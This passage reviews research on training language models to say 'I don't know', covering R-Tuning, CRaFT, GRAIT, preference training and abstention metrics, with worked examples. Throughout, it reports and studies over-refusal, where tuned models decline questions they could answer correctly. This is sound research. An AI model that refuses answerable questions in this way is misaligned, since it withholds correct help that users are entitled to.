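The measure doesn't account for how often the model answers. After replacement training, LLaMA-7B scored 46.4% on in-domain MMLU questions, compared with 33.3% for the ordinary version, but it answered fewer than 10% of them, so it answered about 4% of all the questions correctly.

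Zhang and colleagues also report each model's accuracy before fine-tuning, both on the whole test set and on the questions that the tuned model answered. From these figures and the answer rate, we can calculate how often each tuned model abstained on questions it got right before tuning and on those it got wrong.

| In-domain test, replacement targets | Abstained where untrained model was wrong | Abstained where untrained model was right |
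|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 80% | 12% |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 80% | 16% |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 84% | 17% |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 94% | 95% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 92% | 85% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 68% | 43% |

On ParaRel, the models clearly learned something about their own knowledge. On MMLU, the two smaller models mostly stopped answering, but this is less of a failure than it looks, because they scored about as well as random guessing before fine-tuning and so knew few of the answers. LLaMA-13B's 43% also overstates the problem. If it abstained on earlier lucky guesses as often as on earlier errors, it abstained on only about a fifth of the questions it knew.

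### Average precision, worked through

For padded models, which always give an answer, Zhang and colleagues use average precision. They rank the answers from most to least confident and go down the list. At position $k$, the precision $P(k)$ is the share of the top $k$ answers that are correct, and the recall $R(k)$ is the share of all the correct answers that appear in the top $k$. With $R(0) = 0$, the score is:

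$$AP = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(R(k) - R(k-1)\big)\,P(k)$$

(The paper's printed formula starts at $k = 0$, where precision is undefined, so this is the usual form.) Suppose a model answers five questions and gets three right.

| Rank by confidence | Answer | Precision $P(k)$ | Recall $R(k)$ | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| 2 | correct | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.333 |
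| 3 | wrong | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 4 | correct | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0.250 |
| 5 | wrong | 3/5 | 3/3 | 0 |

The average precision is 0.917. If the same five answers came in the order wrong, correct, wrong, correct, correct, it would be 0.533, although accuracy would still be 60%. With all three correct answers first, it would be 1. The worst possible order still scores 0.478, because the score depends on how many answers are right as well as on their order. On a long list, a random order scores about the same as the model's accuracy.

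Average precision helps separate knowledge from reluctance because making a model uniformly less confident would leave the order of its answers, and therefore the score, unchanged. A rise in the score can't come from a blanket increase in refusals alone. But average precision doesn't measure how many questions the model would decline at a given threshold, so a padded model with a high score can still over-refuse.

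### In-domain results on ParaRel and MMLU

The table gives average precision, in percent, on in-domain test questions. It includes R-Tuning-U, the variant that labels questions by entropy. "Ten samples" means that an ordinarily fine-tuned model answered each test question ten times. The most common answer counted as its reply, and the share of samples that gave that answer counted as its confidence.

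| Test set and model | Ordinary, answer probability | Ordinary, ten samples | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 92.89 | 88.53 | 93.23 | 93.33 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 93.32 | 87.92 | 93.64 | 94.39 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 94.00 | 89.40 | 94.44 | 95.39 |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 24.19 | 24.25 | 24.96 | 24.60 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 58.16 | 48.34 | 59.05 | 64.69 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 51.93 | 58.69 | 68.87 | 66.00 |

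R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in all six in-domain comparisons with answers ranked by their probability, but in five the gain was less than one point. The exception is LLaMA-13B on MMLU, where R-Tuning led by 17 points. Part of that lead comes from the ordinarily fine-tuned 13B model scoring below its 7B counterpart, even though it answered more questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning had left the 13B model's confidence poorly matched to its accuracy. They don't report how much the scores varied between training runs, so the drop could be partly noise.

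The 17-point lead did not recur when they trained on five datasets at once. The 13B model then scored 73.81 on MMLU with R-Tuning and 74.95 with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning scored higher in 6 of the 15 in-domain comparisons, once by only 0.01 points. R-Tuning had its largest gains on HotpotQA, whose questions come with documents. Averaged over the five datasets, R-Tuning led by about 3 points for the smallest model, almost nothing for the 7B model and about 4 points for the 13B model. In the single-dataset experiments, ordinary fine-tuning scored higher in two of the six out-of-domain comparisons.

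These are results for small models from 2023, and R-Tuning now serves mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

### Learned uncertainty against uncertainty measured at test time

R-Tuning-U also beat the ten-sample method in all six comparisons, by 5 to 6 points on ParaRel and by up to 16 on MMLU. This surprised Zhang and colleagues, who expected sampling answers to a test question to measure the model's uncertainty more accurately than training on other questions would. R-Tuning-U also took less computation to use, since it needed one answer per question instead of ten. Its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, with an average gap (the expected calibration error) of 0.02 to 0.06 on ParaRel, compared with 0.23 to 0.26 for the ten-sample method.

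The ten-sample method is a weak baseline, though, because its confidence can take only ten values and many answers tie. On ParaRel, ranking the ordinary model's answers by their probability did better, and R-Tuning-U's advantage over that ranking is only 0.4 to 1.4 points. On MMLU, R-Tuning-U's advantage remains large for the two bigger models, at about 7 and 14 points.

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that learning to predict uncertainty puts information about confidence into the model's hidden states, which then helps it answer easy questions. They did not examine the hidden states. They also used R-Tuning-U's confidence in being "sure" to rank the answers of the ordinarily fine-tuned model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites this as an early example of one model deciding which of another model's answers to release.

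It did not work well. Average precision on ParaRel was between 73 and 80, below even that of the ten-sample method. The word "sure" may be a poor predictor of whether another model's answers are correct, or the precision of R-Tuning's combined score may come mostly from the answer's own probability. The average probability of "sure" also differed by no more than about 1.5 points between R-Tuning-U's own answers and the ordinary model's. Many of the answers were probably identical, but the small difference fits the suspicion that a padded model's rating depends mostly on the question and little on the answer.

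## Correcting over-refusal: the methods that followed R-Tuning

Fine-tuning a model to abstain on unknown questions also makes it abstain on some known ones. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, with an abstention as the target for every question the model had not answered correctly in all ten attempts. Their breakdown of the test results implies that the tuned model abstained on 84% of the unknown questions and 43% of the known ones.

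Over-refusal also occurs in newer models. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied R-Tuning to Qwen2.5-7B, using Natural Questions for both training and testing. The tuned model abstained on 87% of the test questions and answered 9% correctly. Before tuning, with only a prompt that allowed it to abstain, the model answered 23% correctly.

Most of the methods that followed R-Tuning are based on an explanation of why over-refusal happens, and they change the training data or objective to address that cause.

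### Why abstention spreads to known questions

Each known question has its own answer, but the unknown questions all share one target, or a few similar ones. A model can therefore lower its training loss on all the unknown questions by making "I don't know" more likely for every question. This raises the loss on the known questions, but that adds little to the total loss if they are a minority of the training set.

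An experiment by Cheng and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained Llama 2 7B on labels made for two other models, Mistral 7B and Baichuan2 7B. Both sets of labels had more abstention targets than Llama's own. Llama abstained on 43% of its known questions when trained on its own labels, about 61% with Mistral's, and about 81% with Baichuan2's. The borrowed labels were also wrong for Llama more often, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more abstention targets from the effect of worse labels. But when the researchers kept Llama's own labels and only raised the number of correct answers required for a question to count as known, correct answers also fell and abstentions rose.

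Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, name two further causes of over-refusal. The first, static conflict, occurs when two questions look almost the same to the model, but it is trained to answer one and decline the other. For example, a model might know the capital of Kyrgyzstan but not that of Tajikistan. The activations for the two questions may be so similar that the model can't learn to treat them differently. If abstention targets outnumber answers, as they did four to one in the researchers' training sets, the model will probably decline both.

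Zhu and colleagues measured static conflict by matching each question that had an abstention target with the most similar known question, based on activations at the model's last layer. They counted a pair as a conflict if its cosine similarity was above 0.97 (1 means that the two sets of activations point in the same direction). Sorting questions by correctness alone, as R-Tuning does, produced many conflicts across several models and datasets.

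The second cause, dynamic conflict, comes from changes in the model during training. Developers label the questions once, before fine-tuning starts. Fine-tuning can then enable the model to answer some questions it got wrong earlier, but their target is still "I don't know", so the model learns to decline questions it can now answer.

### CRaFT: removing conflicting and outdated labels

Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to remove both conflicts from the training set. The first stage measures what the model knows and how that changes during a short trial run, and the second selects the training questions.

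1. The researchers measure the model's correctness and certainty on every question. For open questions, the model answers ten times. Correctness is the share of right answers, and certainty is the average similarity between the answers. For multiple choice, correctness is the probability that the model gives to the right option, and certainty is high when the model puts most of its probability on one option.
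2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers almost perfectly. They call this rehearsal training, and its purpose is to see how fine-tuning alone moves the model's knowledge without teaching it new facts. Then they measure correctness again.
3. They discard the unknown questions whose correctness rose during the rehearsal.
4. From what is left, they keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest.
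5. They fine-tune the original model, not the rehearsed copy, on this selection.

Step 4 targets static conflict by leaving a gap between the two groups. It also excludes the questions that the model confidently gets wrong, so the model is not directly trained to abstain on its own misconceptions.

Zhu and colleagues argue mathematically for using certainty. A small change in the activations, they argue, can flip an answer from right to wrong but can change the certainty only slightly, so similar questions should have similar certainty. This holds if correctness means whether the model's top answer is right, but not for their multiple-choice measure, because the probability of the right option changes as smoothly as certainty does. In that case the benefit may come simply from discarding the questions in the middle.

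The evidence for dynamic conflict is also weaker than it first looks. After rehearsal on 1,000 MMLU questions, Llama 3 8B's correctness rose on 69% of the questions where it had started below 0.5. This count includes any increase, even from 0.20 to 0.21, so it doesn't show that the model learned to answer 69% of its unknown questions. On TriviaQA, where correctness changes in steps of 0.1, it rose on only 12%.

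(The printed algorithm also discards unknown questions whose correctness stayed the same. For open questions, that would remove everything the model got wrong ten times out of ten, since a score of zero can't fall. The caption of a figure in the paper says that only questions with rising correctness are excluded, which makes more sense.)

The table shows the in-domain results. Each cell gives the percentages of test questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and abstained on. "R-Tuning" here means the replacement version, which uses "I don't know" as the target.

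| Model and test set | Untrained | R-Tuning | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 / 1.6 | 44.5 / 39.6 / 15.9 | 43.9 / 36.4 / 19.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 / 0.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 / 40.4 | 38.5 / 12.9 / 48.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 / 0.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0.0 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 |

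Although CRaFT was meant to reduce over-refusal, it abstained more than R-Tuning and gave fewer correct answers in all four tests. The paper's case for CRaFT rests on the truthful helpfulness score, which is the share of correct answers minus a weighted share of wrong ones. The weight is the untrained model's ratio of right to wrong answers, so a model that abstains at random scores zero. On this score, CRaFT beat R-Tuning by 13.6 points for Llama 3 on MMLU and by 1 to 4 points in the other three tests.

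With Llama 3 on MMLU, CRaFT scored higher than R-Tuning but also abstained more often. It gave 12.0 points fewer wrong answers and 10.6 points fewer correct ones. If the extra abstentions had fallen at random, they would have removed about three correct answers for every wrong one, so CRaFT's model was clearly better at choosing which questions to decline. But a user would still have lost about one in six of the correct answers that R-Tuning gave.

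The rehearsal filter alone beat R-Tuning in all four comparisons, but by less than two points in three of them. Certainty alone raised the score in three comparisons and lowered it by 6 points in the fourth, Llama 3 on TriviaQA. The size of the rehearsal set had little effect on TriviaQA. On MMLU, scores ranged from 27.7 to 34.0 across set sizes from 200 to 1,629 questions, with the highest at 1,000.

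CRaFT also takes a lot of compute for open-ended questions. Generating ten answers to every TriviaQA training question both before and after the rehearsal means roughly 1.75 million answers, and the rehearsal itself is an extra fine-tuning run.

### GRAIT: choosing abstention examples by their gradients

*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem by estimating how training on one question will affect the model's behavior on others, rather than by looking at the model's answers.

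The estimate uses gradients. The gradient of the loss on an example shows how each of the model's weights would have to change to raise that loss fastest, and training moves the weights the other way. If two examples have similar gradients, a training step on one will lower the loss on the other as well. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, a training example $x$ lowers the loss on another example $x'$ by approximately

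$$\mathcal{I}(x, x') = \eta\,\langle \nabla L(x), \nabla L(x') \rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large and positive when two gradients point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

GRAIT computes a gradient for every question with "I don't know" as the target, including the known ones. Write $g(x)$ for that gradient, $\bar{g}_U$ for its average over the unknown questions and $\bar{g}_K$ for its average over the known questions. The method uses two scores for each unknown question:

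$$\mathcal{I}^{\text{ref}}(x) = \langle g(x), \bar{g}_U \rangle \qquad\qquad \mathcal{I}^{\text{sta}}(x) = \langle g(x), \bar{g}_U - \bar{g}_K \rangle$$

GRAIT's first score, refusal influence, is based on the paper's observation that an abstention example does most to reduce wrong answers when its gradient is close to the average gradient for unknown questions. GRAIT ranks the unknown questions by this score and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

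The second score, stable influence, comes from the paper's second observation, that over-refusal depends on how much the same example also pushes the model to abstain on known questions. Here $g(x)$ is the effect of training on one example, and $\bar{g}_U$ and $\bar{g}_K$ are the average effects of learning to abstain on unknown and known questions. Subtracting $\bar{g}_K$ from $\bar{g}_U$ leaves what is specific to unknown questions, so a high score means that the example teaches abstention more on unknown questions than on known ones.

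During training, GRAIT multiplies the loss on each selected abstention example by a weight:

$$\omega(x) = \frac{e^{\mathcal{I}^{\text{sta}}(x)/\tau}}{\text{average of } e^{\mathcal{I}^{\text{sta}}/\tau} \text{ over the selected examples}}$$

The constant $\tau$, which the researchers set to 0.05, controls how unequal the weights are. The weights average 1, so examples with high stable influence count for more and the others for less.

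A made-up model with two parameters shows how the scores differ. Suppose $\bar{g}_U = (0.3, 0.2)$ and $\bar{g}_K = (0.3, 0)$. Example A has the gradient $(0.4, 0)$ and example B has $(0.2, 0.3)$. Both have a refusal influence of 0.12, so the first score doesn't distinguish them. The stable influence is 0 for A and 0.06 for B, because A only changes the parameter that makes the model abstain on everything. If these were the only two examples, A would get a weight of 0.46 and B a weight of 1.54.

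The derivation of stable influence makes two assumptions that are hard to reconcile. It assumes that the average gradients for answering and abstaining are orthogonal, which the researchers found to be nearly true on Llama 2 7B. It also assumes that whatever makes "I don't know" more likely on a known question makes the correct answer less likely by about the same amount. If the gradients were exactly orthogonal, a small step of abstention training would leave the loss on correct answers unchanged, and the second assumption would fail. Stable influence is still a sensible heuristic, but the derivation doesn't prove that it measures over-refusal.

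The table gives in-domain results from the GRAIT paper in the same format as before (correct / wrong / abstained).

| Model and test set | R-Tuning | CRaFT | GRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 44.5 / 39.6 / 15.9 | 43.9 / 36.4 / 19.7 | 43.5 / 27.1 / 29.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 52.2 / 35.9 / 11.9 | 47.8 / 28.1 / 24.1 | 43.6 / 18.4 / 38.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 | 50.4 / 6.9 / 42.7 |
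| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 56.6 / 28.3 / 15.1 | 57.8 / 27.7 / 14.5 | 55.3 / 18.3 / 26.4 |

GRAIT had the fewest wrong answers and the highest truthful helpfulness score in every row, but also the fewest correct answers. The tradeoff was most favorable for Llama 2 on MMLU, where GRAIT's wrong-answer rate was 12.5 points lower than R-Tuning's and its correct-answer rate was only 1 point lower.

GRAIT's weighting, meant to reduce over-refusal, contributed little. Removing it lowered the score by 0.1 to 1.4 points and the share of correct answers by 0.7 to 1.7 points. Most of the gain came from the choice of training questions, both known and unknown. GRAIT keeps the known questions that the model answers most reliably. With the full method, Llama 3 on MMLU gave 50.4% correct and 6.9% wrong answers. When the researchers picked known questions at random instead, it gave 61.4% and 20.5%, about the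 same as R-Tuning. They attribute the difference to static conflict, since the most reliably answered questions look least like the unknown ones. The model probably also learns to answer only very easy questions, because those are the only ones it sees answered in training. CRaFT selects known questions in a similar way, which may be why both methods abstain so much.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces over-refusal but does not eliminate it. Across the abstention examples, influence on unknown questions and influence on known ones had a correlation of 0.886. The examples that best train a model to decline unknown questions are mostly the same ones that train it to decline known ones, so reweighting them can only partly correct over-refusal.

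The comparison between the two papers also depends on the training setup. For TriviaQA, CRaFT updated all of the model's weights, while GRAIT used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices. With LoRA, CRaFT scored 2.0 for Llama 3, against 21.5 in its own paper. CRaFT's original TriviaQA scores, 23.3 and 21.5, are both higher than GRAIT's corresponding scores of 22.0 and 18.5. GRAIT's lead on this dataset may therefore hold only for LoRA training.

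### Training on preferences between answering and abstaining

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model one target per question. For a known question, the target is the answer, and nothing in the data marks "I don't know" as a mistake. Preference training adds that information by giving the model two responses to the same question and training it to favor one.

Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the standard algorithms for this. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B in the ordinary way on half of their labelled questions. They then sampled several responses from that model to each question in the other half and built pairs from them. For a known question, the preferred response was a correct answer and the rejected one was an abstention. For an unknown question, the preferred response was the abstention and the rejected one was a wrong answer that the model had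 given. DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred response to question $x$ and $y^-$ the rejected one, $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, and $\pi_0$ gives those of a frozen copy from before DPO. The function $\sigma$ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ scales that input. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy. For a known question, the rejected response is an abstention, so the loss directly penalises a rise in the probability of abstaining. Cheng and colleagues also kept some ordinary supervised loss on the preferred responses, because with DPO alone the model sometimes got the wording of the abstention wrong.

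They compared DPO with other ways of using the same preferences. In best-of-ten sampling, the supervised model gives ten responses to each test question, and a reward model trained on the preference pairs picks one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The table gives percentages of all TriviaQA test questions. Because of the ten-out-of-ten rule, "abstained on unknown" can include questions that the model would usually get right.

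| Method | Answered correctly | Abstained on unknown | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt allowing abstention | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 |
| DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 |
| Best of ten | 38.4 | 40.6 | 79.0 |
| PPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 |

Compared with supervised fine-tuning, DPO raised correct answers by 10.7 points and lowered justified abstentions by 7.6. The sum rose by only 3 points, so most of the change came from answering more often, with a smaller improvement in telling known questions from unknown ones. A developer may still want this, because the supervised model abstained so often that it gave fewer correct answers than the same model with a prompt, and DPO restored the lost correct answers.

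A later comparison is less favorable. Gao and colleagues tested RLKF, which applies DPO to preferences that depend on how consistently the model answers, on their in-domain dataset, Natural Questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 28.7% of questions correctly and 40.6% wrongly after RLKF, compared with 24.8% and 18.4% after R-Tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 24.9% and 31.9% after RLKF, compared with 9.3% and 3.3% after R-Tuning. Preference training does reduce over-refusal, but in these results it did so largely by making the models answer more often in general.

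Researchers have also used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own sampled responses. Gao and colleagues found that a fixed reward for abstaining can quickly lead a model to abstain on almost everything, so they reward abstention only when none of the model's sampled answers is correct. An and Xu reward the model for correctly judging its confidence in each answer.

### Supervised targets that reflect degrees of knowledge

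Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, kept supervised fine-tuning but changed the labels and targets. They trained Llama 2 13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, with ten sampled answers for each. Their simplest method, Absolute, treats a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is correct. This is the opposite extreme from Cheng and colleagues' rule, and it gives only about a quarter of the training questions abstention targets.

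The next methods, Confidence and Multisample, were meant to teach the model how well it knew each answer. The Confidence methods put a statement such as "I'm about 90% confident" before the answers to known questions, with the confidence given as a number or in words. Multisample uses all ten responses to a question as separate training examples, keeping the correct ones and replacing each wrong one with an abstention. A question that the model gets right nine times out of ten therefore appears nine times with an answer and once with "I don't know".

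Unlike most of the other papers, this one reports over-refusal directly, as the share of questions that the original model answered correctly and the tuned model declined. The table lists this next to the share of the original model's wrong answers that became abstentions.

| Method | Abstained where originally wrong | Abstained where originally right |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allowing abstention | 33.8% | 12.5% |
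| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% |
| Confidence, as a number | 61.1% | 12.4% |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9% | 10.7% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% |

All four methods abstained far more often on questions the model had got wrong than on those it had got right. Confidence in words probably offers the best tradeoff, with 11 points more justified abstention than Absolute and less than 1 point more over-refusal. Multisample abstains more on both kinds of question, as its targets would suggest. A question the model gets right three times out of ten counts as known under Absolute, but under Multisample it produces seven abstention targets and three answer targets.

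Absolute's 9.9% looks much better than the 43% that follows from Cheng and colleagues' figures for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the difference comes from the larger model and different definitions of a known question. The labelling rule probably matters too, but a lenient rule also leaves the model answering more questions it should refuse. Absolute abstained on less than half of the questions that the original model got wrong, while the model in Cheng and colleagues' experiment abstained on 84% of its unknown ones.

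Accuracy figures can hide over-refusal. With Confidence in words, accuracy was 73.3%, almost the same as the original model's 73.7%, although the model declined 10.7% of the questions the original got right. This is possible partly because the researchers counted a response as accurate if it contained the correct answer, even if it also contained a phrase such as "I'm not able to". The model may also have correctly answered some questions that the original got wrong.

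Yang, Chern and colleagues also checked whether abstention training made the model less useful for other tasks, such as summarising and creative writing. GPT-4 rated the original model's responses 8.62 out of 10 on average, and those of the Confidence and Multisample models 8.61 and 8.56. In this test, at least, training the model to abstain on factual questions had little effect on its usefulness for these other tasks.

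GeoDe, a supervised method from 2026, addresses static conflict by keeping only the questions furthest from a probe's boundary. On TriviaQA, it improved on R-Tuning in both parts of the reliability score that An and colleagues use. For Llama 3 8B, the score for answering known questions rose from 77.3 to 80.9, and the score for abstaining on unknown ones rose from 71.6 to 73.7. For Qwen3-8B, the scores rose from 75.8 to 77.7 and from 74.3 to 77.4. The gains are small, but a model that had only become more or less reluctant to answer would be unlikely to improve on both.

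### How the methods compare

The figures in the table below come from different models, test sets and definitions of a known question, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The CRaFT and GRAIT papers also don't give the share of known questions that the model declined, so for those two methods the table shows the fall in correct answers instead. That fall can understate over-refusal, because newly correct answers can offset some of the losses, or overstate it, because some of the lost answers became wrong answers rather than abstentions. Every method needs reference answers for at least some of the questions.

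| Method | Remedy | What it needs besides reference answers | Effect on questions the model could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, Confidence and Multisample, from Yang, Chern and colleagues | Lenient labels, or targets that reflect how often the model is right | Ten sampled answers per question | Abstained on 9.9% to 15.9% of questions answered correctly before (Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA) |
| Supervised fine-tuning, from Cheng and colleagues | None, with strict labels | Ten sampled answers per question | Abstained on about 43% of known questions (Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA) |
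| DPO, from Cheng and colleagues | Marks abstention on a known question as the worse response | The same, plus more sampled responses and a second training run | Correct answers at 39.3% of all questions, against 28.6% for supervised fine-tuning (same model and test) |
| CRaFT, from Zhu and colleagues | Drops questions with uncertain or changing labels | Two rounds of measurement and a rehearsal run | Correct answers fell from 66.8% to 53.3% on MMLU and to 43.5% on TriviaQA (Llama 3 8B) |
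| GRAIT, from Zhu, Jiang and colleagues | Selects and weights abstention examples by their effect on other questions | A gradient for every question | Correct answers fell from 66.8% to 50.4% on MMLU and to 55.3% on TriviaQA (Llama 3 8B) |
| GeoDe, from An and colleagues | Drops questions near the probe's boundary | Access to activations and a trained probe | Score for answering known questions at 80.9, against 77.3 for R-Tuning (Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA) |

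## Measuring transfer: telling better abstention from more refusal everywhere

A tuned model that abstains more often in a new domain may have learned to recognise questions it can't answer, or may only have become more reluctant to answer anything. To tell the two apart, an out-of-domain test needs to measure at least the abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions, both before and after training. If the test is about the model's own knowledge, it should use unknown and known questions instead. Both groups should come from the same source, because otherwise the model could separate them by subject, length or phrasing.

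The strictest version of this design matches the questions one to one. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, using 263 pairs of tasks. An agent should carry out the first task in each pair and decline the second, which differs by one change, such as a missing detail or two records that contradict each other. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability $p$ passes a share $p(1-p)$ of the pairs, at most 25%. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5%.

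### The abstention table and the scores built on it

An and Xu sort a tuned model's replies into five counts, according to whether the model could answer each question before training.

| | Tuned model is right | Tuned model is wrong | Tuned model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before training | $N_1$ | $N_2$ | $N_3$ |
| Unknown before training | no count | $N_4$ | $N_5$ |

Leaving the cell empty is a small flaw, because fine-tuning sometimes enables a model to answer a question it used to get wrong. A careful evaluator would count those answers separately instead of adding them to $N_4$. The cell is correctly empty for questions that nobody can answer. The usual scores are computed from the other five cells.

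| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | $N_4 / (N_4 + N_5)$ |
| Over-refusal rate | $N_3 / (N_1 + N_2 + N_3)$ |
| Abstention recall | $N_5 / (N_4 + N_5)$ |
| Abstention precision | $N_5 / (N_3 + N_5)$ |
| Abstention F1 | $2N_5 / (N_3 + N_4 + 2N_5)$ |
| Answer F1 | $2N_1 / (2N_1 + 2N_2 + N_3 + N_4)$ |

Recall is the share of unknown questions that the model declines, so it equals one minus the hallucination rate. Precision is the share of abstentions that were justified. Abstention F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Kirichenko and colleagues report mainly recall, because the models they tested generally had high precision. That is reasonable for models as released, but abstention training can lower precision sharply, so recall alone isn't enough to evaluate a tuned model.

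Precision and abstention F1 also depend on the mix of questions. In An and Xu's test, Qwen2.5-7B answered 27.6% of Natural Questions correctly before training. After R-Tuning on ParaRel, its abstention F1 on Natural Questions was 84.5, but a model that abstained on every question would have scored 84.0, because nearly three quarters of the questions were unknown. The tuned model answered only 4.5% of the questions correctly.

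An and Xu's reliability score, which combines the two F1 scores, guards against this. For the tuned Qwen2.5-7B it was 38.7.

CRaFT's truthful helpfulness score uses shares of all the test questions instead. Zhu and colleagues proposed it because they found that earlier evaluations used either several measures that are hard to improve together or a single flawed one.

$$\text{THS} = P_c - \frac{P_c^0}{P_w^0}\,P_w$$

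Here $P_c$ and $P_w$ are the percentages of questions the tuned model answers correctly and wrongly, and $P_c^0$ and $P_w^0$ are the same percentages for the untrained model.

The weight on wrong answers depends on how hard the dataset is for the untrained model, not on how much harm a wrong answer does. Llama 3 8B answered 66.8% of MMLU correctly and 33.1% wrongly, so one wrong answer cancels about two correct ones. For a model that gets 6% of a hard dataset right, a wrong answer would cancel only about a sixteenth of a correct one. Truthful helpfulness scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable.

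If the model gives a confidence score with each answer, an evaluator can draw an accuracy-coverage curve. For each threshold $t$:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{\text{answers with confidence} \ge t}{\text{all questions}} \qquad \text{accuracy}(t) = \frac{\text{correct answers with confidence} \ge t}{\text{answers with confidence} \ge t}$$

Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage, the share of questions the model answers. Accuracy on those questions should rise if confidence is informative. If confidence is random, the curve of accuracy against coverage is flat. Average precision also depends on how well confidence ranks the answers. A model trained to say "I don't know" gives only one point, which an evaluator can compare, at the same coverage, with the curve for the model before refusal training. If the point lies on the curve, the developer could have got the same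 accuracy and coverage by withholding the earlier model's least confident answers.

### Sensitivity and willingness to abstain

Signal detection theory separates how well a model distinguishes two groups of questions from how readily it abstains. It assumes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence in favour of abstaining, and that the model abstains when the evidence passes a threshold. The measure $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the average evidence for unanswerable questions and for answerable ones, in standard deviations. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the theory to study when language models act, gives the standard formulas:

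$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

For abstention, $H$ is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions and $F$ is the rate on answerable ones. The function $z$ converts a rate to a number of standard deviations, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.8) \approx 0.84$. A model that abstains at the same rate on both groups has a $d'$ of 0. A negative $c$ means the model abstains readily. If training makes a model abstain more often without making it better at telling the two groups apart, $c$ should fall and $d'$ should stay about the same.

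### Two tuned models with the same headline result

Suppose a model takes an invented test with 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, and is right whenever it attempts an answerable one. Before tuning, it abstains on 30% of the unanswerable questions and 5% of the answerable ones. Two ways of tuning it produce models A and B, which both abstain on 80% of the unanswerable questions, but A abstains on 20% of the answerable ones and B on 70%.

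Overall, A abstains on half of the questions and B on three quarters, so the table includes random abstainers with those rates. The weight in the truthful helpfulness score is 1 because the untrained model would get half of the questions right if it had to answer them all.

| Model | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable | Difference in points | $d'$ | Abstention F1 | Reliability score | Truthful helpfulness |
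|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 5% | 25 | 1.12 | 44.4 | 54.9 | 12.5 |
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 60 | 1.68 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 30.0 |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 10 | 0.32 | 64.0 | 49.2 | 5.0 |
| Random, as often as A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Random, as often as B | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 | 60.0 | 42.9 | 0 |
| Always abstains | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 | 0 |

A paper that reported only the first column would make A and B look equally successful, although A became much better at telling the two groups apart and B became worse. Abstention F1 ranks B above the untrained model, and ranks a model that always abstains above B. The reliability score is a better measure, but it places B slightly below a model that abstains at random on half of all questions, even though B can still tell the groups apart a little. If the questions came in matched pairs and the model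 treated each question independently, A would pass 64% of the pairs, while B would pass 24%, no better than chance.

Accuracy on answered questions can also mislead. Model B gets 30 of its 50 answers right (60%), compared with 95 of 165 (58%) before training. Its accuracy rose slightly even though B became worse at telling the groups apart.

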